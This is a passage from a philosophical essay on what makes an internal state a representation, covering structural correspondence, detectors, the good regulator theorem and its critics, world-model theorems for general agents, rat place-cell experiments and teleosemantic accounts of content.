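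Artiga gives the example of the primary visual cortex, where cells that lie close together respond to nearby parts of the visual field, so their layout resembles a map. One hypothesis is that this layout only saves energy, by keeping the connections between cells short. If that is right, one could move the cells around without changing their connections, and the animal would see equally well. The relation between the cells' positions and the visual field is natural and physical, but on this hypothesis the animal's vision does not depend on it.

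Another option is to require the mapping to be simple. This would exclude Putnam's rock, whose mapping is a list of states that we drew up after the event. For neural networks, the restriction to linear maps serves this purpose. The Pythia results give it some support, since the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. Sutter and colleagues find the restriction appealing but say that they cannot justify it formally, and linear maps still sometimes did better than the model. There is also growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a strict limit would count those as absent. Testing on new names seems a better check than simplicity alone, since it penalises a map for memorising its examples rather than for being complicated, though it does not settle how complicated a map may be.

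Even a simple mapping can leave it unclear what a model's activations represent. Williams discusses a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, which compared the activations that colour words produce in language models with a standard three-dimensional space of colours. The two structures matched to a modest but statistically significant degree. The match could be a coincidence, or it could arise because the activations mirror how people use colour words, which happens to mirror the colours.

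Shea proposes that something in the system must be sensitive to the relation between the vehicles. Suppose the bodies of the rat's place cells differed in hue, and cells for neighbouring places happened to be close in hue. This relation would be physical, and it would map simply onto the relation between the places. But the rest of the brain does not respond to a cell's hue, so if someone dyed all the cells green, the rat would find its way exactly as before. The brain does respond to which cells activate which, so a change to those connections could send the rat the wrong way.

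This requirement also helps distinguish structural representations from simple detectors. Morgan (2013) and several later critics have argued that simple detectors already satisfy the usual definition of a structural representation. Artiga illustrates this with a cell in a cricket's ear that responds to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off, and ultrasound has a frequency 20,000 times higher than the background noise. "Fires 50 times faster than" then corresponds to "has a frequency 20,000 times higher than". But if a drug made the cell fire 100 times faster instead of 50, and it still switched on for bats, the cricket would escape just as often, because escaping depends on the cell being in the right state at the right time, whatever the ratio between the states.

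However, the requirement excludes some cases in which a relation between vehicles matters. A bee can learn to associate yellow with nectar, so that one brain state comes to trigger another. This helps the bee because the link in its brain matches a dependable link between yellow flowers and nectar. Artiga imagines a child who paints the flowers in a garden pink. Bees that learn to associate pink with nectar will do badly once the paint is gone. Yet the bee probably lacks the further mechanism that Shea's condition requires, which would respond to the strength of the link in its brain.

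By contrast, the condition may admit the way the brain tracks which features belong together. On one hypothesis, cells for *yellow* and cells for *round* fire in synchrony when a single object has both features, and other cells detect the timing. This is very unlike a map, because the relation between the cells always indicates the same thing. A stricter definition could require the system to perform several kinds of mathematical operation on its vehicles. This would probably exclude the synchronized cells, but it would admit insects that find food by comparing a remembered view of a landmark with the current one. Artiga worries that, as the conditions accumulate, they rather than the shared structure explain why something counts as a representation.

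Sensitivity also restricts only the relation inside the system, not the one in the world. The rat's brain responds to which cells activate which, but this relation still mirrors the one we invented for the teaspoon, the Moon and the hat. Shea therefore adds that the relation in the world must be significant for what the system has the function of doing. Which places are next to each other is significant for a rat that has to reach food, unlike our invented relation. This seems the right kind of restriction, but it depends on an account of functions and of what it means for a system to exploit a correspondence.

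### Resemblance runs in both directions

Nelson Goodman raised a different objection in the 1960s. The Duke of Wellington resembles his portrait as much as it resembles him, but he does not represent it. Everything also resembles itself, though hardly anything represents itself. Mutual information shares the defect of holding equally in both directions.

An isomorphism is symmetric in this way. If f takes each cell to its place and preserves the relations, then the inverse of f takes each place to its cell and also preserves them, so the corridor corresponds to the rat's brain. A homomorphism need not be symmetric. If the rat had two cells for the food, four cells would map onto three places, and no function maps three places onto four cells. But it would be odd if the corridor stopped representing the rat's brain only because the brain had one more cell.

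A better reply is that correspondence is only one ingredient of representation, and another supplies the direction. The rat's brain responds to relations among its cells in a way that helps the rat get around the corridor, but the corridor does not respond to relations among its places in a way that helps it do anything with the rat's brain. This reply implies that shared structure is not enough for representation, which Newman's argument already gives us reason to accept. The direction can also change. If someone spilled ink on a street map and walked around the town to work out what the map showed under the stain, the streets would temporarily stand in for the map.

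## Whether successful control requires a model of the world

A rat's map may help it reach food, but a thermostat keeps a room warm without anything that looks like a map. Still, anything that reliably controls part of the world might have to contain a model of that part. If someone could prove this, successful control would be evidence of a model, and we would not need to look inside the system for one.

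### A dispute about thermostats

In 2009, Richard Kennaway argued on the online forum LessWrong that a thermostat contains no model of the room. He took a model to be a set of signals that relate to each other in the same way as the corresponding things outside, which is roughly a structural correspondence. A thermostat turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another, and this rule does not correspond to anything in the room. Kennaway allowed that one could call the bend of the metal strip a trivial model of temperature, with one variable and no structure, but a thermometer contains the same model and controls nothing. The engineer who designed the thermostat had a model of the room but did not put it into the device. Engineers do sometimes build models into controllers, such as the Smith predictor, which simulates a slow-responding process to help control it.

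SilasBarta, another member of the forum, replied that a controller has a model of its environment if and only if there is mutual information between the two. The thermostat has a model by this definition, because someone who knows the sensor reading can describe the room more briefly. Vladimir Nesov complained that Kennaway had not made clear what a model is, since under the right interpretation even a rock is a model of the universe, though a useless one.

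Both replies face familiar objections. Mutual information is symmetric, so it would also make the room a model of the thermostat, and Nesov's rock is much like Putnam's. Kennaway's definition is stricter, but Newman's argument applies to it too unless something fixes the correspondence between the model and the world.

Two older examples support Kennaway. The philosopher Tim van Gelder discussed the governor that James Watt used on steam engines. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When it speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, because the two continuously affect each other and match only when the engine is running steadily. He thought that equations for how each affects the other explain the governor better than calling the angle a representation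 does. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots whose sensors drove their movements fairly directly, and argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at an obstacle whenever it needs to has little reason to store a description of it.

### The good regulator theorem

The most famous argument on the other side comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's action, and Z the outcome, which S and R determine together. For a heated room, S could be the weather, R the heater's setting and Z the temperature indoors. Regulation is successful, on their definition, when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible:

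H(Z) = −Σ p(z) · log₂ p(z)

Entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcome becomes harder to predict. (A heater that kept the room at exactly 5 degrees all winter would get a perfect score, so this measures steadiness and not comfort.)

The proof first shows that, in any given state of the system, every action an optimal regulator might take leads to the same outcome. Suppose half of all days are mild, and on those days the room is at 20 degrees whatever the heater does. On cold days the heater picks at random, with equal probability, between a high setting, which gives 20 degrees, and a low one, which gives 18. The room is then at 20 degrees on 75% of days and at 18 on the other 25%, so the entropy of its temperature is about 0.81 bits. If the heater always chose the high setting on cold days, the entropy would be 0. In general, a regulator whose actions in one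 state lead to different outcomes can lower the entropy by shifting towards the more common outcome, so it is not optimal.

If several actions in a state lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop all but one and do equally well. It then takes exactly one action in each state, so R is a function of S. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator the simplest optimal regulator, and count it as a model of the system because a mapping from the system's states determines its actions.

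They concluded that a successful regulator must make a model, and that the theorem lays the foundation for a "theoretical neurology", since the brain regulates its owner's survival. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani lists psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists who cite the theorem as showing that brains or robots need internal models. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem has any implications for consciousness, but grants that regulation requires a model and that a thermostat contains one "in the relevant sense".

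However, Conant and Ashby's proof shows only that *some* optimal regulator is a function of the system's state, while the title claims this of every good regulator. They concede that other regulators may do just as well without being models, but call them unnecessarily complex. They count a regulator as simple if it has no randomness, which is not what engineers usually mean by the word. Thobani points out that a regulator without noise may take more work to build.

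A bigger problem is that a constant is also a function. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator. Its angle is a function of the hole's position, since it is 63 degrees wherever the hole is, but the putter clearly does not model the hole.

Wentworth (2021) adds in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof gives the regulator direct access to S, so a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model. Giving the regulator sensor data from which it could work out S fixes this problem. But the theorem then shows only that the regulator behaves *as if* it first worked out S and then acted on the result, when it might get from the data to the action in some other way.

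### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth also proves a stronger result for a regulator that meets four conditions. The regulator makes optimal decisions. It receives information in at least two stages, so it has to store something from the earlier stage. It stores as little as it can without doing worse. And it can face many different tasks, depending on the later information.

Suppose a rat explores a maze in the morning and finds out only in the evening whether it is hungry or thirsty. If it were always hungry, it would need to remember only where the food was. Because it could be either, it must remember where the water was too.

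The proof generalises this. The rat's "posterior" is the set of probabilities that the morning's evidence gives to the possible layouts of the maze. If two mornings lead to the same posterior, the same choices are best in the evening, so a rat that stores as little as possible will store the same thing on both. If they lead to different posteriors, the fourth condition guarantees that the best choices differ for some evening task, so the rat must store something different. What the rat stores therefore matches the posterior one-to-one.

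This result gives a much better reason to expect a model than the 1970 theorem does. It concerns what the regulator stores internally, and a regulator that stored only a constant would fail. But real animals don't meet its conditions, because none is optimal or stores the bare minimum. A thermostat doesn't meet them either, because it has only one task and stores almost nothing between readings.

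### The internal model principle

In the 1970s, control theorists developed a family of more rigorous results known as the internal model principle. Cruise control shows why the principle is plausible. Suppose a car has to hold its speed up a long, even slope. Once the speed is right, the error is zero, but the engine still has to work harder than on the flat. A controller that responded only to the current error would ease off, and the car would slow down. A better controller has an internal quantity that builds up while the car is too slow and keeps its value when the error reaches zero. A steeper slope leads to a higher value, and the value stays constant for as long as the slope does.

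Thobani examines a general version of the principle, which W. M. Wonham published in 2018. It divides the world into a source of disturbances (the slope), the thing under control (the car) and the controller. It makes four assumptions:

1. The state of the disturbance fixes the states of the controller and the thing under control.
2. When control is perfect, one could work out the initial state of the disturbance from the full sequence of the controller's states.
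3. The system ends up in a set of good states, at least in the long run.
4. While it is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its current one.

Different states of the disturbance therefore always go with different states of the controller, so the controller's changes mirror the disturbance's. This rules out the fixed putter wherever the disturbance varies. It also counts against Kennaway's claim that a cruise control contains no model. The cruise control's stored quantity corresponds to the slope and behaves as the slope does, although a single constant number is about as simple as a model could be.

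Thobani's counterexample is the suspension spring of a bicycle. The disturbance is the height of the ground under the front wheel and how much that height is about to change. The controller's state is the length of the spring and how much that length is changing. Higher ground compresses the spring more, so each state of the ground goes with a different state of the spring. Suppose that each change in height is half the one before, and that the ground becomes level after the first change smaller than 0.1. If the ground first rises by 0.8, it then rises by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 before becoming level. The bicycle counts as being in a good state when it is level. All four assumptions hold, so the spring should contain a model of the ground.

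Thobani gives two reasons to deny that it does. First, the match is only a by-product of the ground pushing on the spring, so it plays no part in predicting the ground or choosing an action. Second, the spring carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it, so nobody could run the spring "offline" to find out what the ground will do next.

The spring arguably isn't controlling anything in this example. The bicycle becomes level because the ground does, and would do so with a rigid fork too. This doesn't defend the principle but is another gap in it, because none of the four assumptions requires the controller to be responsible for the success.

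A defender could also require that the disturbance not affect the controller while control is perfect. The spring would fail this test, but Thobani describes a rock on a beach that would pass it. High and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. No later wave moves the rock. The rock also contains a natural clock, such as steady radioactive decay. Its position and clock together determine whether the current wave is high or low, so we can sort the rock's states into two groups that match the high and low waves exactly. But we made the groups by looking at the waves, just as Putnam's mapping used a list of the rock's states, and nothing in the rock responds to which group it is in.

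Thobani concludes that a real model must make predictions that an agent can use to succeed at something. This excludes the spring and the rock. The cruise control is harder to classify, because its stored value sets the throttle but does not obviously predict anything.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove, with hardly any assumptions, that every good regulator has a model. But they redefine "has a model" to mean that an observer can consistently interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as sensor readings come in.

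Consider a thermostat in a room that warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating off when it reads 21 degrees and on when it reads 19. We want the room to stay between 19 and 21. If we start at 19 degrees with the heating on, the system goes through four combinations again and again:

| Minute | Heating | Room |
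|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | 19 |
| 1 | on | 20 |
| 2 | off | 21 |
| 3 | off | 20 |

Virgo and colleagues call such a collection of combinations a regulating set. It must not be empty, every combination in it must be good, and the system must never leave it. An agent is a good regulator if there is at least one such set. We interpret an agent in a given internal state as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set. For example, we interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the heating is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off.

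These beliefs change as they should. If the thermostat believes that the room is at 19 or 20 and the heating is on, it should expect 20 or 21 next. If the reading is then 21, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at 21, but the thermostat switches to the state that means "20 or 21". This is less precise but still true, and the definition allows an agent to forget details. The general proof works the same way. Because the system never leaves the regulating set, the new state of the environment is always among those paired with the agent's new state.

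The interpretation even allows for error. A thermostat in a cold room with a candle under its strip falsely "believes" the room is at 20 or 21 degrees. But the observer chose the goal, and someone who thought the thermostat's job was to keep its own strip at a steady temperature would find no mistake. The observer also decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, and which regulating set to use. Virgo and colleagues therefore say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, though the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

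The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes and is effectively that everything is as it should be. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial. They contrast it with a detective whose attributed beliefs would change with each clue as he rules out suspects. Their theorem covers both cases because it does not specify how detailed a regulator's model must be. Kennaway could therefore accept the theorem and still maintain that a thermostat has no model in his sense.

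### Agents that can pursue many goals

Most of the difficulties so far come from systems, such as thermostats, that can achieve a single goal without keeping track of much. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what follows if an agent can achieve many different goals, including ones that take many steps.

The theorem applies to an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to each possible next state *s′* with a fixed probability P. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. A goal of depth *n* is a sequence of up to *n* steps that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its next action for each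 goal and history. The theorem assumes that this rule involves no randomness and that, for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever gives a robot a token 30% of the time. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left and then get at most 2 tokens from ten pulls, or it can turn right and then get at least 3. An optimal robot turns right, because the chance of at least 3 tokens is about 62%. If we change the options to at most 3 tokens or at least 4, the robot turns left, because the chance of at most 3 is about 65%. Someone who did not know how often the lever gives a token could infer from this switch that the probability is between about 26% and 36%. With more pulls, the estimate becomes more precise.

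For an agent that is less than optimal, the switch may come slightly too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.25 for goals of depth 11 and about 0.08 for goals of depth 101. For an agent with δ = 0.9, which may fail very often, the same limit of about 0.08 requires goals of depth 801. The bound is less informative about rare events. If P = 0.01, then with δ = 0.2 and a depth of 101 the error could be nearly 0.016, which is more than P, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

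Few real agents are competent at every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents that failed completely at some goals. They trained these agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The guarantee sets no limit on the error for such agents, but a version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

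They also proved that the result fails for agents with only immediate goals. An agent that has to reach a state on its very next move needs to know which action is most likely to get it there, but not how likely that is. The same policy can be optimal for very different probabilities, so we can't recover the probabilities from the policy. This fits the thermostat, Brooks's robots (at least when they are just avoiding obstacles) and the fixed putter. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) makes the same point about the good regulator theorem, that a constant policy can be enough for immediate control but fails when a task requires coordinating many steps.

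Between these extremes are agents with a single long-term goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much an optimal policy for one such goal reveals about the environment. With *n* states and *m* actions, there are mⁿ possible policies. If we initially know nothing about the environment, each policy is equally likely to be optimal, so learning which one is optimal gives us n · log₂ m bits. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, though a full description of the environment would need 1,900 separate probabilities.

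This is SilasBarta's measure, applied to policies instead of sensor readings. We can infer little from it about what is inside an agent, because even a policy of always taking the same action reveals 46 bits if we know that it is optimal. Much of that information comes from our knowledge that the agent succeeds.

### Hidden states and random choices

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the state of the environment and agents that act partly at random. For these partly random agents, δ must be below 0.5. A robot that tossed a coin to choose between left and right would always have at least half the best possible chance of winning its bet, but its choices would reveal nothing about the lever.

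The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. As there is no time limit, an agent that wanders at random will eventually find the lever and pull it as many times as the goal requires. It only has to get the first move right, which places the bet. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has, because the goals are about the real states and not about what the agent observes. If we define the goals by observations instead, the agent doesn't need to know the probabilities.

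Nayebi defines success by observations and reaches a different conclusion. Two environments can have different hidden workings and still produce the same observations, so good performance is not in general enough to recover those workings. But it does constrain the agent's memory. Suppose a junction in a maze looks the same whichever way the rat came, but the food is on the left if it came from the nest and on the right if it came from the water. A rat that usually predicts correctly what it will find must be in a different internal state in the two cases. The agent has to distinguish two histories only if its tasks test the difference between them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also examines memory rather than policy, for agents that have access only to their own past observations.

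### Whether the extracted model belongs to the agent

Recovering a good model of the environment from a robot's policy does not show that the robot has this model. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but does not show that the agent uses the model to plan or knows what it contains.

The case against calling it the robot's model is easiest to see with a lookup table. The table lists whether to turn left or right first for each goal in the proof, and the robot follows it. We could calculate the lever's 30% chance of giving a reward by comparing many entries, but no single part of the robot would stand for that chance.

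One reply is that no physical system could hold such a table, because the number of possible goals grows too fast with depth. A robot that could achieve all of them would have to work out the answers from something more compact. I think this is a good reason to expect capable agents to have internal models, but it goes beyond the theorem, whose proof needs only a small set of goals. With 20 states, 5 actions and 100 attempts at each transition, there are about 200,000 bets, and a table of that size would fit easily on a phone.

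A better argument for the agent's side is that the information must come from the agent, although this shows only that the agent carries the information, as the lookup table does. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, a flexible map could find an algorithm in an untrained network because the map had learned the task. The method of Richens and colleagues, by contrast, is the same for every agent and environment, and it gets no information directly from the environment. If it returns 0.3 for one lever and 0.6 for another, the difference must come from the agent's choices.

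It would also help if the extracted model could be wrong. The theorem assumes that the agent does well in the real environment, so the model has to be roughly accurate. Richens and colleagues point out that one can instead assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own model. The same method then recovers that model, including its mistakes. If a robot consistently bet as if the lever paid half the time, the method would recover its false estimate of 0.5. However, this version assumes that the agent has a model, which is what we wanted to establish.

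The lookup table and a robot that calculates its bets from one stored estimate could make exactly the same choices, so we can't tell them apart from the policy alone. We could distinguish them by changing what they store. Changing the robot's estimate from 0.3 to 0.6 would alter its bets on every goal that involves the lever, in a way that would make sense if the lever had improved, whereas changing one entry in the table would alter only one bet.

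## Being used by the system and having a function

The robot relies on its stored estimate whenever it bets on the lever, so changing the estimate would change its bets. Many philosophers think the permissive view leaves out this reliance. They hold that a state that tracks or mirrors the world represents it only if the system uses the state in the right way. Most also require the state to have a function, something it is supposed to do and may fail to do.

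### The job description challenge

Ramsey's job description challenge starts from the idea that representations belong to one kind because of what they do. Pictures, sentences and engravings share no physical property, but they all work as representations for us. The challenge is to explain what a brain state does that is relevantly similar.

In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin uses a gun's firing pin to illustrate the problem. The pin strikes the cartridge more or less only when someone has pulled the trigger, so its position carries information about the trigger. Gunmakers include the pin because of this dependence, so it arguably has the function of indicating that someone has pulled the trigger. But we can understand how a gun works without saying that the pin represents anything. It passes a push from one part to another, as Ramsey's relays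 do. The metal strip in a thermostat seems to work in much the same way.

The usual way to meet the challenge is by analogy. If a brain state does for a rat what a map does for a hiker, it works as a representation because it works as a map. An analogy can also count against calling a state a representation. If the state does what a battery does, we gain nothing by saying it represents how much longer some process can run, and we might look for a code when we should be asking how the system stores energy.

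Poldrack thinks states in brains and artificial networks meet Ramsey's job description. Poldrack's example is a greyscale photograph of a pet cat. It has about 1.5 million pixels with 256 possible shades each, which allows 256^1,542,984 different pictures. No system could store a separate response to each one, so a system that recognises cats needs internal states that reflect regularities in the world. This is a good argument that intelligent systems need structured internal states, but Ramsey could accept the argument and still ask what those states do that a long chain of relays would not.

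### Exploiting a match

A map helps a hiker because it matches the terrain. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, propose that a system exploits a structural correspondence when the degree of match between its internal structure and the world is a cause of its success or failure. They use James Woodward's account of causation, in which X causes Y if and only if there are background conditions in which an intervention that changed only X would change Y. Here X is the degree of match, and Y is how well the system performs some task, such as how often a rat finds food.

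One might object that we can change the match between the map and the maze only by changing one of them, so we could drop the match and call the map the cause. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the map explains what the rat does, but not whether it succeeds. Suppose a corridor splits into a left and a right arm, and the rat's internal map links food to one of them.

| | Food in the left arm | Food in the right arm |
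|---|---|---|
| Map links food to the left arm | rat finds it | rat misses it |
| Map links food to the right arm | rat misses it | rat finds it |

The rat's map determines which way it turns. If the food is equally likely to be in either arm, someone who knows only the map has no better than a 50% chance of predicting whether the rat will find the food, but they could predict this every time if they knew whether the map matched the maze.

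Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect success to increase as the match gets closer, but only up to a point, because a very detailed map takes more time and energy to build and use and may copy accidental details that won't recur.

Shea's condition likewise requires that success depend on the match, but it also requires that the system be sensitive to the relation between the vehicles. Williams shows why sensitivity is not enough by imagining that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain processes the distances between its own patterns, the asteroids make no difference to whether the frog eats. In the same way, the teaspoon, the Moon and Napoleon's hat make no difference to whether the rat finds its food.

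### Place cells and routes not yet taken

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported recordings from 76 cells in the hippocampus of freely moving rats. Eight of the cells fired mainly when the rat was in one part of a platform and facing a particular way. Alme and colleagues later recorded from rats in eleven different rooms and found a different pattern of place-cell activity in each. These studies show that the cells' activity varies with location and that a rat can keep many maps apart, but not that the rat uses the maps.

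Evidence of use comes partly from activity that does not match the rat's current position. Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007) recorded from rats that paused at a choice point in a maze. While a rat stood still, cells for places further along fired in order, first down one arm and then down the other.

Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster (2013) recorded from up to 250 place cells at once, in four rats, in an arena two metres square with 36 identical food wells. From trial to trial, the food alternated between a fixed "home" well and an unpredictable one. Before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a brief sequence that traced a path from its current position to the home well. The sequences predicted the path the rat was about to take, even when it had not made that journey before.

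A detector that only responds to the current location could not produce such sequences. They fit what Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe as offline use, in which the system changes the internal structure by its own processes and another part of the system uses the result, for example to choose a route. The choice is then only as good as the match between those internal changes and what would really happen on the way. The recordings are good evidence for the internal changes, but it is less clear whether anything uses the result, because a sequence that comes before a journey could be a by-product of a decision made elsewhere in the brain.

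Experiments that interfere with the hippocampus help show whether an animal uses these signals. Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues (2012) interrupted ripples, the short bursts of activity in which most replay happens, while rats learned a W-shaped track. The rats did worse on trips that required them to remember which arm they had just left, but not on simpler return trips. Robinson and colleagues (2020) used light to activate small groups of place cells in mice that ran along a virtual corridor for a reward. When the team activated cells for the reward location, the mice tended to lick as if they had reached it.

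So the rest of the brain does respond to place cells. But activating a few cells tests whether those cells matter, not whether the relations among them do, and a ripple contains more than a sequence of places. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe a more direct test. After a rat had learned a maze, a researcher would distort the connections among its place cells by a known amount and see whether its performance fell in proportion. *Neural representations unobserved* (2023) argues that nobody has yet observed a structural representation in neural activity at any scale. That seems too strong if it means there is no evidence for one, but none of the experiments so far shows that the match itself causes success.

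### Whether detectors do the same job

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think that mere detectors don't exploit a structural correspondence. They argue that the relations among the shapes of a thermostat's strip don't matter if each shape occurs at the right temperature and has the right effect, just as the ratio between the firing rates of the cricket's cell made no difference to its escape. Detectors also only react, the way someone who knows a city well may turn left on seeing the church. Someone with satellite navigation instead follows a process inside the device, which could equally plan a trip for next week.

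The philosophers Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that detectors and maps differ only in degree. The frog's success also depends on a match, since it gets a meal if its cell fires at a fly and nothing if the cell fires at a shadow. They also imagine a series of spring scales. The first spring lengthens by a centimetre for every full gram, the next for every two grams, and so on up to a spring that moves only when the load reaches 100 kilograms. Each scale preserves the order of weights more coarsely than the one before, and the last is a switch that detects heavy objects.

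This is a good reason to accept that detectors correspond structurally to what they detect, but it doesn't show that anything uses the correspondence. Shea gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for different predators. Suppose the calls for taller predators happened to be higher in pitch. The monkeys respond to each call separately, so they would escape just as often if someone rearranged the pitches, as long as each call remained recognisable.

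Facchin answers that a detector always depends on one relation, order in time. If a leopard comes before a snake but the monkeys give the snake call before the leopard call, some will probably die. But the wrong order does harm only because at least one call is wrong when a monkey gives it. The calls work even if the monkeys don't keep track of the order, so it is hard to see what they gain from it beyond the benefit of each call.

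Facchin's machines are more troublesome. One, a robot, had to keep a moving target in view. When no target was visible, a touch sensor fed its own noisy output back into itself, which set the robot spinning until it found one. Detectors can therefore do more than react.

The other is an imaginary smoke detector for fires that leave heavy fumes near the floor, beyond the reach of a ceiling sensor. Its designer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the sensor detects the fire and then keeps the alarm ringing as it discharges. A longer fire produces more fumes and more charge, so the charge tracks fumes that the device never touches. A timer also stops the alarm unless a heat-sensitive strip confirms the fire. Facchin argues that the capacitor meets all four conditions in Gładziejewski's fullest account of structural representation, even though it is just a battery for the alarm. It corresponds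 to its target, it uses the correspondence to guide behaviour, it works without contact with the target, and the device can detect its errors.

If the device does not exploit order in time, the capacitor fails the second condition. A defender could also accept that the capacitor represents the fumes, which would be surprising but not disastrous, because an ordinary smoke detector and a firing pin would still fail the other conditions. The capacitor would also be a very poor representation compared with the rat's map, because it has only a single quantity that falls over time, while the rat's place cells can run through several routes from the same starting point, including some that the rat then rejects.

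Philosophers disagree about whether only map-like states count as representations. Miłkowski, in *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda* ("Madness Rather Than Method"), argues that Gładziejewski should not treat only structural representations as genuine, even though the two have defended structural representations together. On what Artiga calls liberal views, a detector is a representation if a specific stimulus typically triggers it and it has a particular effect later in the system. The frog's cell would then be a representation, and we would need to know what it means.

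### How history makes error possible

Exploitation explains success, but we also need a standard for what counts as success. For Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, a part's function is what it contributes to a capacity of the larger mechanism. The heart's function is to pump rather than to thump, because only pumping contributes to circulation. But contributing to an outcome isn't enough to make that outcome a success. A frog's snap feeds the frog and may also help a heron notice the frog, but nobody thinks the snap has succeeded when the heron notices.

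Teleosemantics, a family of theories that began in the 1980s, bases the standard of correctness on history. A trait's function is an effect that earlier examples of the trait had and that helps explain why the trait is still around. Snapping spread among frogs because it fed them, so its function is to feed frogs, not to help herons. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping because of what earlier hearts did. Similarly, a state can have a function it fails to perform, which gives us a notion of error that covariation could not.

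The theories differ over which part of the history matters. Ruth Millikan focuses on the consumer, the part of the system that relies on the state. For her, the content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way selection favoured. Karen Neander focuses on the mechanism that produces the state, and takes the content to be what that mechanism has the function of responding to. David Papineau ties the content of a belief to the condition under which the actions it prompts would satisfy the believer's desires, and the content of desires to the results selection favoured.

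In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gives learning a larger role. A state gets the function of indicating something when learning gives it control over a movement because it indicates that thing. A rat might have an internal state that occurs when a certain tone sounds, and if pressing a bar after the tone brings food, the state comes to trigger the press. This improves on Dretske's earlier account of the child who learns what birds are, because the reward gives the state its function without a teacher having to intend anything.

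On Shea's account, as Williams explains it, a disposition can persist because natural selection favoured it, because it helped an individual to survive, or because feedback reinforced it. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or keep the disposition that produces it.

### What the frog's signal means

These accounts disagree about the frog that snaps at a pellet.

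| Account | What fixes the content | Content | Is the pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | what the snap needed in order to feed frogs | frog food | yes |
| Neander | what the visual mechanism evolved to respond to | small dark moving thing | no |
| Shea | what kept the snap in the population | fly, or nutritious object | yes |

Dretske's account gives no clear answer, because in a pond without pellets the signal indicated all of these at once. Papineau's account is hard to apply unless the frog has desires separate from its beliefs.

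Fodor objected that selection can't distinguish between the candidates. If every small dark moving thing in the pond was a fly, frogs that snapped at flies and frogs that snapped at small dark moving things ate the same meals. But two properties can occur together and still explain different things. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that sifts balls by size, in which the smallest balls are all green. Only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. Likewise, the frog's cell fired because the fly was small, dark and moving, and firing helped the frog because the fly was nutritious. Millikan and Neander can agree on this history but disagree about which part of it determines the content.

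Neander's answer fits neuroscientists' explanations of the visual system, which mention size and movement rather than nutrition. It also allows for error. Toads with damage to a region near the midbrain snap at objects far too large to eat, and on Neander's account their visual system misrepresents those objects. But on the same account, a healthy frog that fills itself with pellets and starves has misrepresented nothing. Neander could say that the frog is unlucky, since small dark moving things are usually food, but one might have hoped that misrepresentation would help explain a failure like this.

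Millikan and Shea do explain it, because the frog's signal is false whenever the snap fails to provide food. The drawback is that the content may involve a difference that no frog can detect. If a fly looks normal but has no food value, the signal *frog food* is false, even though the frog's eyes and brain have worked properly. One content may be better for explaining how the frog sees, and the other for explaining why it thrives. If so, it is not obvious that the signal has just one content.

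Appealing to history works better for ruling out the pattern on the retina as the content. Retinal patterns have never nourished frogs, so Millikan and Shea have no reason to count them as the content. The case is harder for Neander, because the visual mechanism does respond to the pattern. But it evolved to do so as a way of responding to the thing outside the frog, and not the other way round.

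### Swampman and a lucky network

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate, known as Swampman, would behave just as the person does, but he has no ancestors and has learned nothing. A theory that ties content to history therefore implies that his brain states aren't about anything.

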